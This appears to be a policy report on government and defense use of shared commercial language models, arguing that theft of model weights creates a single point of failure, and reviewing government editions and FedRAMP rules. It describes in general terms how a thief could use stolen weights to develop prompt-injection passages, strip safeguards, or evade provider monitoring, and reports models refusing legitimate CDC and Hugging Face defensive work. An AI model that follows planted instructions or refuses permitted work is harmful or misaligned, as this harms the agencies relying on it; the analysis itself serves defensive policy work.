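# Shared Commercial AI Models in Civilian, Government and Defense Use as a Single Point of Failure

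## What a shared model is and what its theft exposes

Civilian agencies, armed forces and intelligence services increasingly buy their artificial intelligence from the companies that sell it to the public. The products are mostly large language models, programs that take in text and produce text, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Training a model is very expensive and selling it again costs little, so a developer offers the same model, or close variants of it, to consumers as a chatbot, to firms as a component of their own software, and to government under separate contracts. A model that serves all these customers at once is a shared model. A single point of failure is a component whose compromise or loss affects every system that depends on it, and the concern is that a shared model is one. Someone who steals a shared model can study it in private, and a weakness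 they find may be present in a tax agency, a hospital and a military headquarters at the same time.

### Weights, base models and services

An AI model's weights are a very large file of numbers that stay the same from one conversation to the next. To produce a reply, the software splits the incoming text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It combines these with the weights through layers of multiplication and addition to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. During training, the developer's computers repeatedly adjust the weights to improve the model's predictions. Engineers don't write the weights themselves and can't tell by looking at them how the finished model will respond to a given text. But the weights can be copied like any other data. A trillion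 weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone who copies the file and has the hardware to run it has the model, while the original stays in place and works as before.

The base model is the trained model from which a developer derives its products. Some products use its weights unchanged and differ only in the standing instructions that the developer puts before every conversation. Others are trained further on a smaller set of examples (fine-tuning), which shifts the weights somewhat. In distillation, the developer trains a new and usually smaller model on the large model's answers. Toner (2026), in testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, gave the example of Gemini Flash, a fast and cheap series that Google distils from its larger Gemini models. Flash has its own weights, so a thief who stole the larger model would not have Flash.

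It can be hard to tell from outside which of these a customer has. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party had this difficulty when they looked for Chinese models inside American companies. Those models are open-weight, meaning that anyone may download the weights, and the committees found that a firm can adapt one, rename it and build it into further products without disclosing its origin. A closed model is easier to trace because its developer at least knows whom it bills, but a hospital that buys an "assistant" from a software firm may still not know whose model it uses, or which version.

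Most users of closed models never hold the weights. They send text to computers run by the developer or a cloud company and receive text back. In ordinary commercial use, the provider can see this traffic. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that Anthropic traced more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to over 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it attributed to three Chinese companies. US agencies tell providers to look for signs such as accounts that run around the clock and new subscriptions that hit their limits immediately, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). A provider that suspects an account can vary its answers, quietly route the account to a weaker model, or close it.

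A provider can do none of this to someone who has the weights. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said it is "difficult to apply guardrails" to open-weight models or to monitor their use, as Shepard and Eastland reported in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*. The same applies to a stolen copy of a closed model.

### Why a private copy helps an attacker

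Language models receive instructions and the material they work on through the same channel, as text, a weakness that conventional software mostly lacks. A letter that a clerk wants summarized can contain wording that the model treats as a command, which security researchers call prompt injection. US agencies report that the Chinese developer MiniMax tried this on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to make it operate as if it were a MiniMax product. Other wording gets a model to answer requests that its developer trained it to refuse.

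The provider can observe anyone who searches for such wording through the service, ban their account, and use their failed attempts to learn what to block. With a private copy, nobody is watching, and only the hardware limits the number of attempts. An outsider using the service also sees little beyond the model's answers, so they mostly have to guess what to try next. Someone who holds the weights can see all the model's intermediate calculations and work out how far a small change in the input would move the model towards or away from a particular answer, then use that to guide the search.

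The holder can also change the model. The House committees estimated that stripping the safeguards from a recent open-weight model by Zhipu, a Chinese developer, would cost a few thousand dollars in computing. That estimate matters for a separate danger, that the thief will use the model for hacking or anything else it is good at. Such use threatens everybody, including people who have never bought an AI product. An attack prepared on the stolen copy threatens only those who run the same model or a closely related one, and this danger, unlike the thief's direct use of the model, grows with every agency that adopts it.

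The thief's advantage has limits. A copy of the weights doesn't include customers' files or passwords, or the separate programs that providers often use to screen inputs and outputs. Some of what the thief has learned may also stop working when the developer replaces the model. But while an organization can change a stolen password in minutes, developing a new base model takes months and a great deal of money, and customers who have built their procedures around the old one may not want to switch.

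### Four failures under one name

People use "single point of failure" for several kinds of failure that have little in common apart from the shared component, and whether open-weight models avoid them depends on the kind. In July 2026 some 25 companies, investors and foundations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published a letter against restrictions on open-weight models. They wrote that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*. According to The News International's summary, *Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft defend open-weight AI against proposed US bans*, open weights avoid the "single points of failure" of closed systems.

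In a theft, an outsider obtains the model's weights and uses them to prepare attacks offline. The model keeps working normally for everyone, so its customers get no sign that they have become more vulnerable.

Tampering means altering the weights, the training data or the surrounding software before delivery, so that every customer installs the alteration along with the product. The attacker does not need to find a weakness in the original model because the alteration adds one. Testing may miss it. The House committees concluded that the behaviour and security properties of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect, and this difficulty is not specific to Chinese models.

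Users can lose access to a model through a technical failure or a commercial decision, such as OpenAI's decision to pull its models from the coding tool Cursor, which Engadget mentions in *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. A model can also be unusable for a particular task while running normally. When AI agents from OpenAI attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's staff first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's Fable 5. The model's safeguards could not distinguish defence from offence and blocked the work, so the staff switched to an open-weight model from the Chinese firm Z.ai.

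A shared model can also cause widespread errors without an attacker. If it misreads a certain kind of table, it will do so in every office that uses it, and two agencies that check each other's figures may agree on a wrong number.

A remedy for one of these risks can do nothing for another, or make it worse. A ministry that runs an open-weight model on its own machines is safe from a vendor's withdrawal, but an attacker can download the weights without having to steal them. Adding a second vendor helps against an outage, but it also adds a second company that someone can steal from. From here on, this report focuses on theft and discusses the other three risks where a choice about theft affects them.

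### One theft, three offices

The theft of a model can harm a particular office only if three further conditions hold. The attacker must be able to get text into the model's input. The version the office uses must be close enough to the stolen one for the attack to work. And the model must have access to data or tools worth misusing. Some offices will meet these conditions more fully than others.

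Suppose a thief copies the weights of a model that a tax agency, a hospital system and a military staff all use. After some weeks with the copy, the thief has found a passage of text that reliably makes the model ignore its customer's instructions and follow those in the passage.

An attacker can easily get the passage to the tax agency, because anybody may write to it. If the agency uses the same weights as the public, the passage will very probably work. But the agency only has the model summarize letters for a clerk, so the worst outcome is a false summary, which the clerk will notice on opening the letter. If the agency later lets the model approve refunds, an attacker could use the same passage to obtain them, even though the model has not changed.

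The hospital system is the reverse. Its assistant can look up records and send messages to patients, which is just the access a thief would want, and it takes in referral letters from outside. But the hospital bought it from a software firm that runs a smaller, distilled variant. The passage may fail there. The thief can't find out from the stolen copy and has to try it on the real hospital, where a failed attempt may leave a trace. (How far government editions differ from the public ones in this respect, and how well attacks carry over between different models, are both empirical questions with some evidence behind them.)

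The military staff's model has the same weights as the stolen copy and can access operational plans, but it runs on a closed network that outsiders cannot write to directly. However, officers load foreign news reports and other outside documents into the system, and the thief could have written one of them. Even then, the model could not send the plans out of the network. The realistic harm is a distorted briefing, which could still be serious.

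Suppose, for illustration, that a developer has a 2% chance in any year of losing a model's weights. If the three offices use models from three developers, and the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one office is exposed in a year is 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%, and the chance that all three are exposed is 0.02³, less than one in 100,000. If they share one model, both chances are 2%. The expected number of exposed offices is 0.06 a year either way, but sharing makes any exposure less likely and exposure of all three at once much more likely. The argument against sharing therefore depends on simultaneous exposure being worse than the same exposure spread over time. That seems right for a government, since its offices rely on one another in an emergency. The weakest assumption here is that the risk stays at 2% when the offices share a model. A model used across many government offices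 attracts more capable thieves, while a single large developer may guard its weights better than three small ones, and nobody outside these companies has good figures for either effect.

### What is publicly known about the threat

As of December 2026, no developer or government appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a leading closed model's weights. Alper, in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, reported for Reuters in the autumn that few cases of stolen weights were known. She was covering letters from Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House's China committee, to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to get at their weights, and for an account of their defences. That a member of Congress with this brief had to ask suggests that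 little is publicly known. The lack of confirmed cases is only slightly reassuring, because copying a file leaves the original in place, so a developer may not know of a theft, and one that does know has commercial reasons to keep quiet.

Copying a model through queries is far better documented than stealing its weights, and the two are easy to confuse because officials describe both as theft. On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, over millions of requests, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies say the companies used resellers known as "transfer stations" to get around regional restrictions,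 and spread their requests over many accounts and cloud services. They think the Chinese government probably knew. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* describes the practice as tacitly encouraged but not directed by Beijing. China rejects the charge of unfair distillation.

In these campaigns, the Chinese developers took only text from the American companies and used it to train their own models, which have different weights. They got neither the original model's file nor the ability to measure that model from inside. In written testimony to the House's China committee in April 2026, Mahmood likewise distinguished older methods of theft and espionage from methods unique to AI. However, a model trained on another's answers may also pick up some of its weaknesses, and could then serve as a rough stand-in for testing attacks, though the agencies' charge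 concerns the copying of capabilities.

The leading case of traditional espionage is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. Prosecutors said he uploaded confidential files to a personal cloud account from May 2022 to May 2023 while he pursued ventures in China. The later indictment counted more than 1,000 files. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, they covered Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. This is technology for training models, and the list does not include model weights. That fits a document from Ding's own company, quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, which proposed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform.

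A jury in San Francisco convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. An FBI official called it the "first-ever conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges" (The Indian Express, *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company*, 2026). That description now needs correcting, because on 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts on the grounds that the evidence did not show Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The trade-secret counts stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced him to a day less than twelve months in prison.

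The case is at most suggestive about the security of model weights. Ding had legitimate access, moved secrets out over about a year, and allegedly had an intern use his badge so that he seemed to be in the office while he was in China. A thousand documents are also much smaller than a frontier model, and a terabyte leaving the network should be easier to notice. The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts (Associated Press, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026), and Ding is appealing his remaining conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the State Department imposed sanctions on his company and four other Chinese firms.

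## How far the government editions differ from the public models

In the three-office example, the thief's passage worked at the tax agency because it ran the public weights, and might have failed at the hospital because it ran something else. With real agencies, the product name rarely shows which case applies. Some government editions are the ordinary commercial model running in a different data centre, while others are models the developer has trained further for military or intelligence work.

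For a government edition, a developer can train the model further and make the filters around it stricter or looser, or remove them. The developer may monitor the traffic or be unable to see it. It can also set different usage terms, host the model on different computers, and deliver new versions on a different schedule. Only further training or a different base model makes the government's weights differ from the ones a thief would take from the commercial service.

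### Claude for Government and Claude Gov

Claude for Government, one of two Anthropic products with similar names, is an application for federal, state and local agencies, with a chat window, shared projects and audit logs. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude for Government* (2026) describes it as built on the same foundation as Claude Enterprise, the company's edition for businesses. It uses the commercial models. According to Anthropic's *Model availability in Claude for Government* (2026), a new model typically appears in the users' menu on the day of its commercial release or within one to two days. The delay depends on Google, whose cloud service Vertex AI runs the models for this product. Nobody audits each new model for FedRAMP, because the authorization covers the hosting. An agency that wants notice, or a choice, before a new model reaches its staff has to ask Anthropic.

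The hosting does differ. Requests go to a Google Cloud environment with FedRAMP High authorization and bypass the computers that serve Anthropic's commercial customers. The isolation from those customers is "logical", which normally means that software enforces it and the hardware may be shared. It is unclear from Anthropic's help pages whether the filters on its commercial service also apply to these requests.

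Anthropic's offer to federal agencies defaults to its cheapest seats, which give access to its Sonnet and Haiku models but not to Opus, its more capable line. Each model has its own weights, so a thief who took only Opus would not have the model that most users under that offer were running. This small difference results from pricing, though, and an agency can move people to a higher tier at any time.

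When Anthropic introduced the Claude Gov models, it said it had built them exclusively for US national security customers and that only people working in classified environments could use them. Much more detail became public after Anthropic sued the government over a Defense Department ban on its products, which followed a dispute over usage limits. On 27 August 2026 the judge ruled mostly in the company's favour. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out undisputed facts about Claude Gov. Many of these rest on evidence that Anthropic submitted and the government did not rebut, so no trial has tested them, but the government had every reason to contest them if it could.

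Anthropic trains the commercial Claude to behave in line with human values and intentions, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene, and binds users to a usage policy. Claude Gov has only some of these protections. Its monitoring program records a risk score for prompts, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the program cannot intervene or affect the model's behaviour. The usage policy that the department's platform partners had accepted as of January 2026 allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and certain kinds of intelligence collection. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These prohibitions were purely contractual, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the department used the model.

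The court found that once Anthropic hands the model to the department or to a prime contractor, the company cannot access, alter or shut down the model, or read the prompts. The model also stays as it was delivered. Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software and has to train a replacement, which the cloud providers and the department test before they approve it for use.

It is less clear how far the weights of Claude Gov differ from those of the public Claude. Anthropic says Claude Gov better understands intelligence and defence documents, cybersecurity data, and languages and dialects that matter to national security, and that it refuses less often when handling classified material. Standing instructions or looser filters might explain the fewer refusals but could hardly improve the model's command of a dialect, so Anthropic very likely trained these models further. In its announcement,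 however, Anthropic does not specify which commercial model it started from or how much training it added. Without both facts, an outsider cannot estimate how closely a stolen commercial Claude would match Claude Gov.

Even the court has confused Claude Gov with Claude for Government. According to its order, Anthropic and the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, agreed in August 2025 to supply Claude Gov to all three branches. Anthropic's *Public Sector FAQs* (2026) connects that offer to Claude for Government instead. The company's version is more plausible, because Anthropic limits Claude Gov to classified environments, where few court clerks or congressional staff work. The distinction affects what a theft would expose, because the court's wording implies that the courts and Congress were using special models, when they were almost certainly offered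 the same ones as the public.

Claude also reaches government by other routes. Amazon's cloud offers it in one region for sensitive unclassified work and in another for material classified Secret. The FAQs do not specify whether the second region serves the commercial models or Claude Gov, so an agency's use of Claude on a classified network does not by itself show that it has a special model. Defence contractors also build Claude into products they sell to the government. In April 2026, according to news reports the court cites, the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying Mythos, a new model that Anthropic was releasing for defensive cybersecurity work.

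### What the refusals at the CDC show

In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, was using the general commercial version of Claude for government work, and the model refused some of its prompts. The government later brought up the episode repeatedly in its case against Anthropic. The court found nothing in the record to suggest that the CDC thought the limits were malicious or even negligent, or that it was unhappy with how Anthropic resolved the problem.

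The order does not describe the prompts. An agency that studies dangerous pathogens will ask questions similar to those of someone trying to make a weapon, and a model sold to everyone cannot easily tell the two apart. Safeguards that suit the public can therefore obstruct the agencies that most need answers, which explains much of the demand for special editions.

A model may refuse a request because it was trained to, or a filter may block the exchange. The developer can exempt one customer from a filter without changing the model's weights, but if the refusal comes from training, the customer may need different weights. Anthropic said it worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the CDC's purposes. That wording suggests, but does not confirm, that the CDC kept the same model and the company changed something around it. Because an exemption from a filter can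 reduce refusals, a lower refusal rate is poor evidence that a government edition has different weights from the public model, even if the difference is large.

### OpenAI's editions

Commercial models have run on isolated government networks since at least 2024, when Microsoft set up GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies on a cloud cut off from the internet. GPT-4 had been on public sale for over a year by then. The isolation kept the agencies' material away from outsiders, but it did not change the model's weights.

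OpenAI's first government edition under its own name also differed from the public version mainly in where it was hosted. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Gov* (2025) describes a version that agencies could install in their own Microsoft cloud accounts. It ran GPT-4o, OpenAI's flagship model at the time, under the same usage policies as the company's other services. Many officials were already using the public products, with OpenAI counting more than 90,000 users in over 3,500 federal, state and local agencies since 2024.

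In April 2026 OpenAI obtained FedRAMP authorization for ChatGPT Enterprise and for its API, the interface through which other software calls its models. Agencies could then use GPT-5.5 in the authorized environment (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI aims to keep this service as close to the commercial one as it can. Its help page, *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*, lists all the commercial API's flagship GPT models as available, but not its specialized models for images, speech or life science. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to federal customers on 10 July 2026, a day after the public release, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (2026), and by late July all staff at the Department of Health and Human Services had access to several GPT-5.6 models.

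The lack of live web search in the FedRAMP edition of ChatGPT gives agencies a little protection. Its search uses only pages that OpenAI has already stored, so someone who plants a malicious passage on a website must wait for OpenAI to store the page before the passage can reach an agency. They also cannot show the agency a different version of the page from the one everyone else sees. The passage may still reach an agency eventually.

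It is harder to tell how far ChatGPT Mil, the edition for the armed forces, differs from the public model. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) promised "a custom version of ChatGPT" for the Defense Department's internal AI platform, with safeguards at both the model and platform levels. When the edition launched on 31 August, the department, calling itself the Department of War, said in a release that the edition brought "a familiar commercial experience" into a secure environment. In Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), an unnamed defence official said it was "engineered in a way to be separate from the commercial model".

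ChatGPT Mil most likely runs a separate copy of a commercial GPT model, perhaps with different instructions and filters. The official's phrase, taken alone, suggests different weights, but the official was explaining that sensitive data could not go into a commercial service and needed "a separate sort of environment". A former official said preparing models for this platform meant finding computers, keeping track of users and their security conditions, compiling data and passing the checks of two security agencies. None of this requires changing the model. Neither OpenAI's February post nor the department's release named the GPT version. Work on the edition had begun in February, and both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 came out before it launched, so the model may be current or several months behind.

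OpenAI described a further agreement, for classified networks, in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). It said it would serve the models only from the cloud, run the safety programs itself and keep updating its classifiers (filters that sort text into harmful and harmless). It also said it would not supply models with the "guardrails off" or without safety training. On this account, OpenAI has an ongoing role in the deployment that Anthropic does not have with Claude Gov. OpenAI wrote this while defending a contested deal, and OpenAI itself drew the contrast with its competitors.

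Contract papers that came out later make the differences less clear. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a document that required OpenAI to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models designed for national security with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was a draft and that it rejected the language. A government lawyer first confirmed the document as the executed contract, then withdrew the confirmation, and the department now says the phrase is in no active contract with OpenAI. The agreement that OpenAI signed on 27 February has the same heading about testing and refining Mission Models, but everything under it is blacked out. The wording on refusals may well have been removed, but the signed agreement still provides for models under a separate name. This fits OpenAI's (2025) earlier offer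 of custom models for national security "on a limited basis".

All four large developers may have done something similar. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that their 2025 contracts with the department mention the "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for problems in intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. "Refinement" could mean further training on military examples, or just better instructions and filters. The government redacted much of the contracts, including the descriptions of deliverables that it added later.

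### Gemini, Grok and the governments that buy the public product

Google's Gemini for Government was the first product on the same military platform, in December 2025, and Grok for Government and ChatGPT Mil later joined it together. Elon Musk's xAI makes Grok, and the military edition carries the supplier name Starshield AI. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that all three have cleared Impact Level 5, which concerns the environment that stores and processes the data. The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* quotes the department's description of Grok, which covers features such as fast and expert modes, persistent projects and reusable "playbooks". Nextgov/FCW mentions additional security functions in the military version of Gemini. A developer could provide all of this with either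 its commercial weights or special ones.

Many public bodies have no special edition. Anthropic considers Claude Enterprise, which runs on its commercial infrastructure, appropriate for most uses by state and local governments. In Britain, the environment department, Defra, has guidance on using ChatGPT for government work that covers the ordinary subscriptions, from the free version to ChatGPT Enterprise (Defra's *ChatGPT*). The guidance doesn't show how many officials use ChatGPT or for what. But any official who uses one of those subscriptions is using a model that OpenAI offers to the public, so a theft in California would expose a British ministry along with the American agencies.

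The table compares the editions. "Open" marks a point that the announcements, help pages, contracts and court findings above leave unsettled.

| Edition | Weights and further training | Filters and monitoring | Usage terms | Hosting | New versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude for Government | Commercial models | Open | Open | Google's Vertex AI, FedRAMP High | Usually within two days of public release |
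| Claude Gov | Dedicated models, very likely trained further; base model and extent open | Fewer refusals; risk scores that Anthropic cannot see; no intervention | Looser than commercial, with two prohibitions (January 2026) | Systems of the department or its contractors | Full replacement after testing; timing open |
| ChatGPT Enterprise for FedRAMP | Commercial flagship models | Open | Open | OpenAI's separate government service | One day after public release for GPT-5.6 |
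| ChatGPT Gov (at launch, 2025) | Commercial GPT-4o | Open | OpenAI's ordinary policies | The agency's own Microsoft cloud | Open |
| ChatGPT Mil | Probably commercial; version open | Safeguards in model and platform; details open | All lawful uses | Government cloud, IL5 | Open |
| OpenAI's classified deployment | Safety-trained; content of "Mission Models" open | OpenAI runs and updates them | Lawful purposes, with three exclusions by OpenAI's account | Cloud only, classified networks | Open |
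| Gemini for Government (military platform) | Open | Added security functions; details open | Open | IL5 | Open |
| Grok for Government (military platform) | Open | Open | Open | IL5 | Open |

### What the differences do to a thief's advantage

A thief who takes the commercial weights of Claude or GPT also has the weights behind Claude for Government or OpenAI's FedRAMP service. With isolated hosting, breaking into the commercial service does not by itself give an intruder the agencies' conversations, and an outsider cannot watch what the agencies ask. But as with the tax agency, a passage of text that takes over the stolen copy will very probably work on the government edition too, unless a filter catches it first.

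The government receives new models almost as soon as the public does, which helps security because attacks prepared on the old model may fail on the new one. But an agency that receives each new model within a day or two has little time to test it, and a thief who steals the newest model knows that civilian agencies are already running it. By contrast, Claude Gov's weights stay fixed until the department has tested and approved a successor, so an attack that works on it keeps working for longer.

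Claude Gov's further training should reduce the thief's advantage by some unknown amount. Fine-tuning usually leaves much of a model's behaviour intact, so a commercial Claude would be a useful but imperfect stand-in. The restriction on who can use Claude Gov probably helps more. Someone preparing an attack on Claude for Government can test it on the public service, at some risk of detection, because the models are the same. Claude Gov has no public service, so an attacker can't test an attack on the model itself before using it. This protection disappears if the thief takes the Claude Gov weights, for instance from a contractor.

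Since the stolen weights do not include the filters, a thief must guess what a filter will block, and may find out only when the attack fails. An edition that drops a filter, or keeps one that records without intervening, removes this obstacle. The risk scores in Claude Gov can't stop an attack, but they may help the department reconstruct it afterwards if somebody reads them.

Refusing harmful requests and resisting planted instructions are different abilities. A model can help an intelligence officer with offensive cyber work and still ignore commands hidden in a document. No one has shown that the government editions' lower refusal rate makes them easier to hijack. Once hijacked, however, an edition trained to refuse less often is more likely to carry out an obviously harmful order that a public model might still refuse.

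The two companies' arrangements on classified networks also affect how a known attack can be stopped. OpenAI, by its own account, can update a classifier to block the offending text without replacing the model. Anthropic cannot reach Claude Gov, so the department would have to add its own filter or wait for a new model. But Anthropic's lack of access also means that an intruder in its offices could not reach the deployed system. The department and OpenAI both have to guard the connection that lets OpenAI change its filters from outside.

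The computers that run a model must hold its weights, so every hosting site is another place from which someone can steal them. Claude's weights sit in Anthropic's commercial infrastructure, in Google's cloud and in at least two government regions of Amazon's. Suppose a thief has a 1% chance in any year of taking the weights from a given site. With five independent sites, the yearly risk of at least one theft is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. The real sites are neither equally secure nor independent, and a classified data centre is presumably much harder to steal from than a commercial one. But if all the sites hold the same weights, a thief needs to breach only the least secure one, and excellent security at the classified site does not stop anyone from studying its model elsewhere.

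The largest gap in the evidence concerns how well attacks on a public model work against its government edition, and it would be fairly easy to fill. The department and the cloud providers already evaluate each new Claude model by comparing its answers with those of earlier models and of people. They could also run passages that hijack the commercial model against Claude Gov and count how many still work. The developers could publish that rate without revealing the weights or the passages, but none appears to have done so for a government edition.

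## FedRAMP and the Defense Department's Impact Levels

Most of the government editions carry a security label such as "FedRAMP High" or "IL5". Officials grant these labels after independent assessors examine the cloud service that runs the model, mainly to see how well it protects the data agencies put into it. The assessors do not examine copies of the same model on the developer's research computers or in its commercial service. An agency can therefore hold every authorization it needs and still rely on a model that someone has stolen from one of those other systems.

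### How FedRAMP works

FedRAMP has screened cloud services for federal agencies for about 15 years and has been established in law since December 2022. The statute describes a "standardized, reusable approach" to services that process unclassified information, according to FedRAMP's *Timeline*. Without that reuse, each agency that wanted the same chatbot would have to test the same data centre separately.

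Rev5 is the older of FedRAMP's two routes to authorization. The provider sets the authorization boundary, then documents how everything inside it meets a long list of controls from SP 800-53, a catalogue published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The controls cover matters such as who may log in, how the service encrypts stored data and how quickly the provider repairs known flaws. The documents can run to thousands of pages, according to FedTech's *FedRAMP 20x Is Live. Now What?* (2026). The provider hires an independent assessor to test the service and must also find an agency to sponsor it. An official at that agency weighs the remaining risk and signs an authorization to operate, and FedRAMP then reviews the package.

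Other agencies can read the same package and sign their own authorizations without repeating the tests. An assessor normally re-examines the service every year (FedRAMP definitions, 2026), and the provider sends its customers regular reports in between. The preview of the rules in FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026) requires an agency to tell FedRAMP if a concern raised by those reports may lead it to stop using the service.

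The boundary determines what the assessor reviews. FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) requires it to include every resource likely to handle federal customer data or affect that data's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Federal customer data means anything an agency uploads or otherwise supplies. For a chatbot, the boundary would include the servers that run the model, the storage that holds the conversations and the staff who administer both. The provider sets the boundary, and FedRAMP wants it narrow enough to avoid unnecessary reviews. Schellman, a firm that conducts these assessments, interprets the rule as excluding any service that neither handles federal data nor could affect it.

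### The 20x reform and the priority route for AI

In March 2025 FedRAMP announced 20x, a replacement for Rev5. A provider shows that it meets a set of "Key Security Indicators", using automated measurements from its systems where possible, instead of describing its compliance with each control. It can apply to FedRAMP directly, without an agency sponsor. FedRAMP's security director told an industry conference that the need for a sponsor had been "a barrier that a lot of cloud service providers ran into" because the sponsoring agency had to do so much work.

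FedRAMP tested the new route on small groups in two pilots. By its own count, one initially produced 12 authorizations from 26 submissions and the other 8 from 14. In June 2026 it issued the Consolidated Rules, which govern both routes until the end of 2028. They replace the old Low, Moderate and High levels with Classes B, C and D, and add an entry-level Class A. FedRAMP now says "certified" instead of "authorized", with the same legal effect. According to MeriTalk's *FedRAMP Finalizes 2026 Cloud Authorization Rules* (2026), Classes B and C opened to all applicants on 31 August.

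Perplexity, an AI company, received the first full Class C certification about two months later. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reported on 3 November that ChatGPT held a Class C certification from the pilot and Gemini for Government a Class B one. Nearly 100 other products, some of them Anthropic's, had started the process. No product had a Class D certification, the equivalent of High, and FedRAMP planned to begin a pilot for that class between October 2026 and March 2027, according to FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x widely available to cloud services* (2026). The High authorization of Claude for Government must therefore come from Rev5. FedRAMP will refuse new Rev5 applications after 11 June 2027 and plans to end existing Rev5 authorizations, which would include Claude's, on 31 December 2028 (Mondaq, *Time For A Change*, 2026).

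AI chat services have had a faster route to FedRAMP authorization since August 2025. To qualify for priority, a service had to offer the administrative features that large organizations expect and be on the government's main purchasing schedule. It also needed demand from at least five large agencies or a recommendation from the council of federal chief information officers. The developer had to be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months of acceptance, and to guarantee that customers' data would stay separate. FedRAMP (2025) listed one priority service, ChatGPT Enterprise, which was then still working towards its first 20x authorization, and said it would add others. The route also gave AI services a place in the second pilot, when most other companies could not apply, but it has probably mattered less since 20x opened to everyone.

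None of these conditions concerns the security of the base model's weights. The closest is a promise that "any model information from training on customer data" will not leave the customer's environment without permission. That would cover a model OpenAI fine-tuned on an agency's files, but not the base model it sells to every customer.

### What the Defense Department adds

The Defense Department starts from FedRAMP's work and adds its own requirements. Its Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) assigns cloud services to Impact Levels based on how sensitive the data is and how much harm a breach would do. According to the DoD's *Cybersecurity Reciprocity Playbook* (2024), the department accepts any service on FedRAMP's marketplace at IL2, the lowest level, and military users may share the cloud environment with the general public. In DISA's *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025), the controls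 for IL4 start from a moderate need for confidentiality and integrity, and those for IL5 and IL6 start from a high need. These details may have changed, because DISA has since updated its cloud guide. Knox Systems' *DoD Cloud Computing SRG* (2026), a vendor's guide, dates the current release to December 2025.

According to DISA's *DoD Cloud Authorization Process* (2024), a military organization that wants a cloud service has to sponsor it and assign at least two analysts to the review. The analysts join a validation team with DISA, the provider and the independent assessor. The assessor tests the service, the team checks the results against the documents, and the provider fixes what it can before another test. DISA then writes a recommendation, a departmental working group comments on it, and DISA's authorizing official decides whether to grant a provisional authorization.

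This authorization covers the general risk of the service. Each organization that uses the service needs its own official to accept the risk for its mission. At IL4 and IL5, traffic passes through gateways that the department controls, and users log in with departmental credentials. DISA receives monthly vulnerability scans, sets deadlines of 30, 90 or 180 days for dealing with any vulnerabilities found, and requires a new assessment every year.

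Much commercial software runs in another company's cloud, and DISA has detailed rules for that case. The software company inherits the cloud's compliance and any failings, and may lose its own authorization if the cloud provider loses one. DISA still assesses the application separately, because the application has to meet many of the same controls. There is no equivalent assessment for the model that the application calls. The model has no authorization of its own that DISA could revoke if someone stole the weights.

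### Claude for Government, layer by layer

Claude for Government consists of Anthropic's application, Google's cloud service Vertex AI and the model that runs there. The application and the cloud service both have FedRAMP High authorization. The model has none because, according to Anthropic's public-sector FAQs, AI models are "software components, not cloud services", and FedRAMP and the Impact Levels apply only to services.

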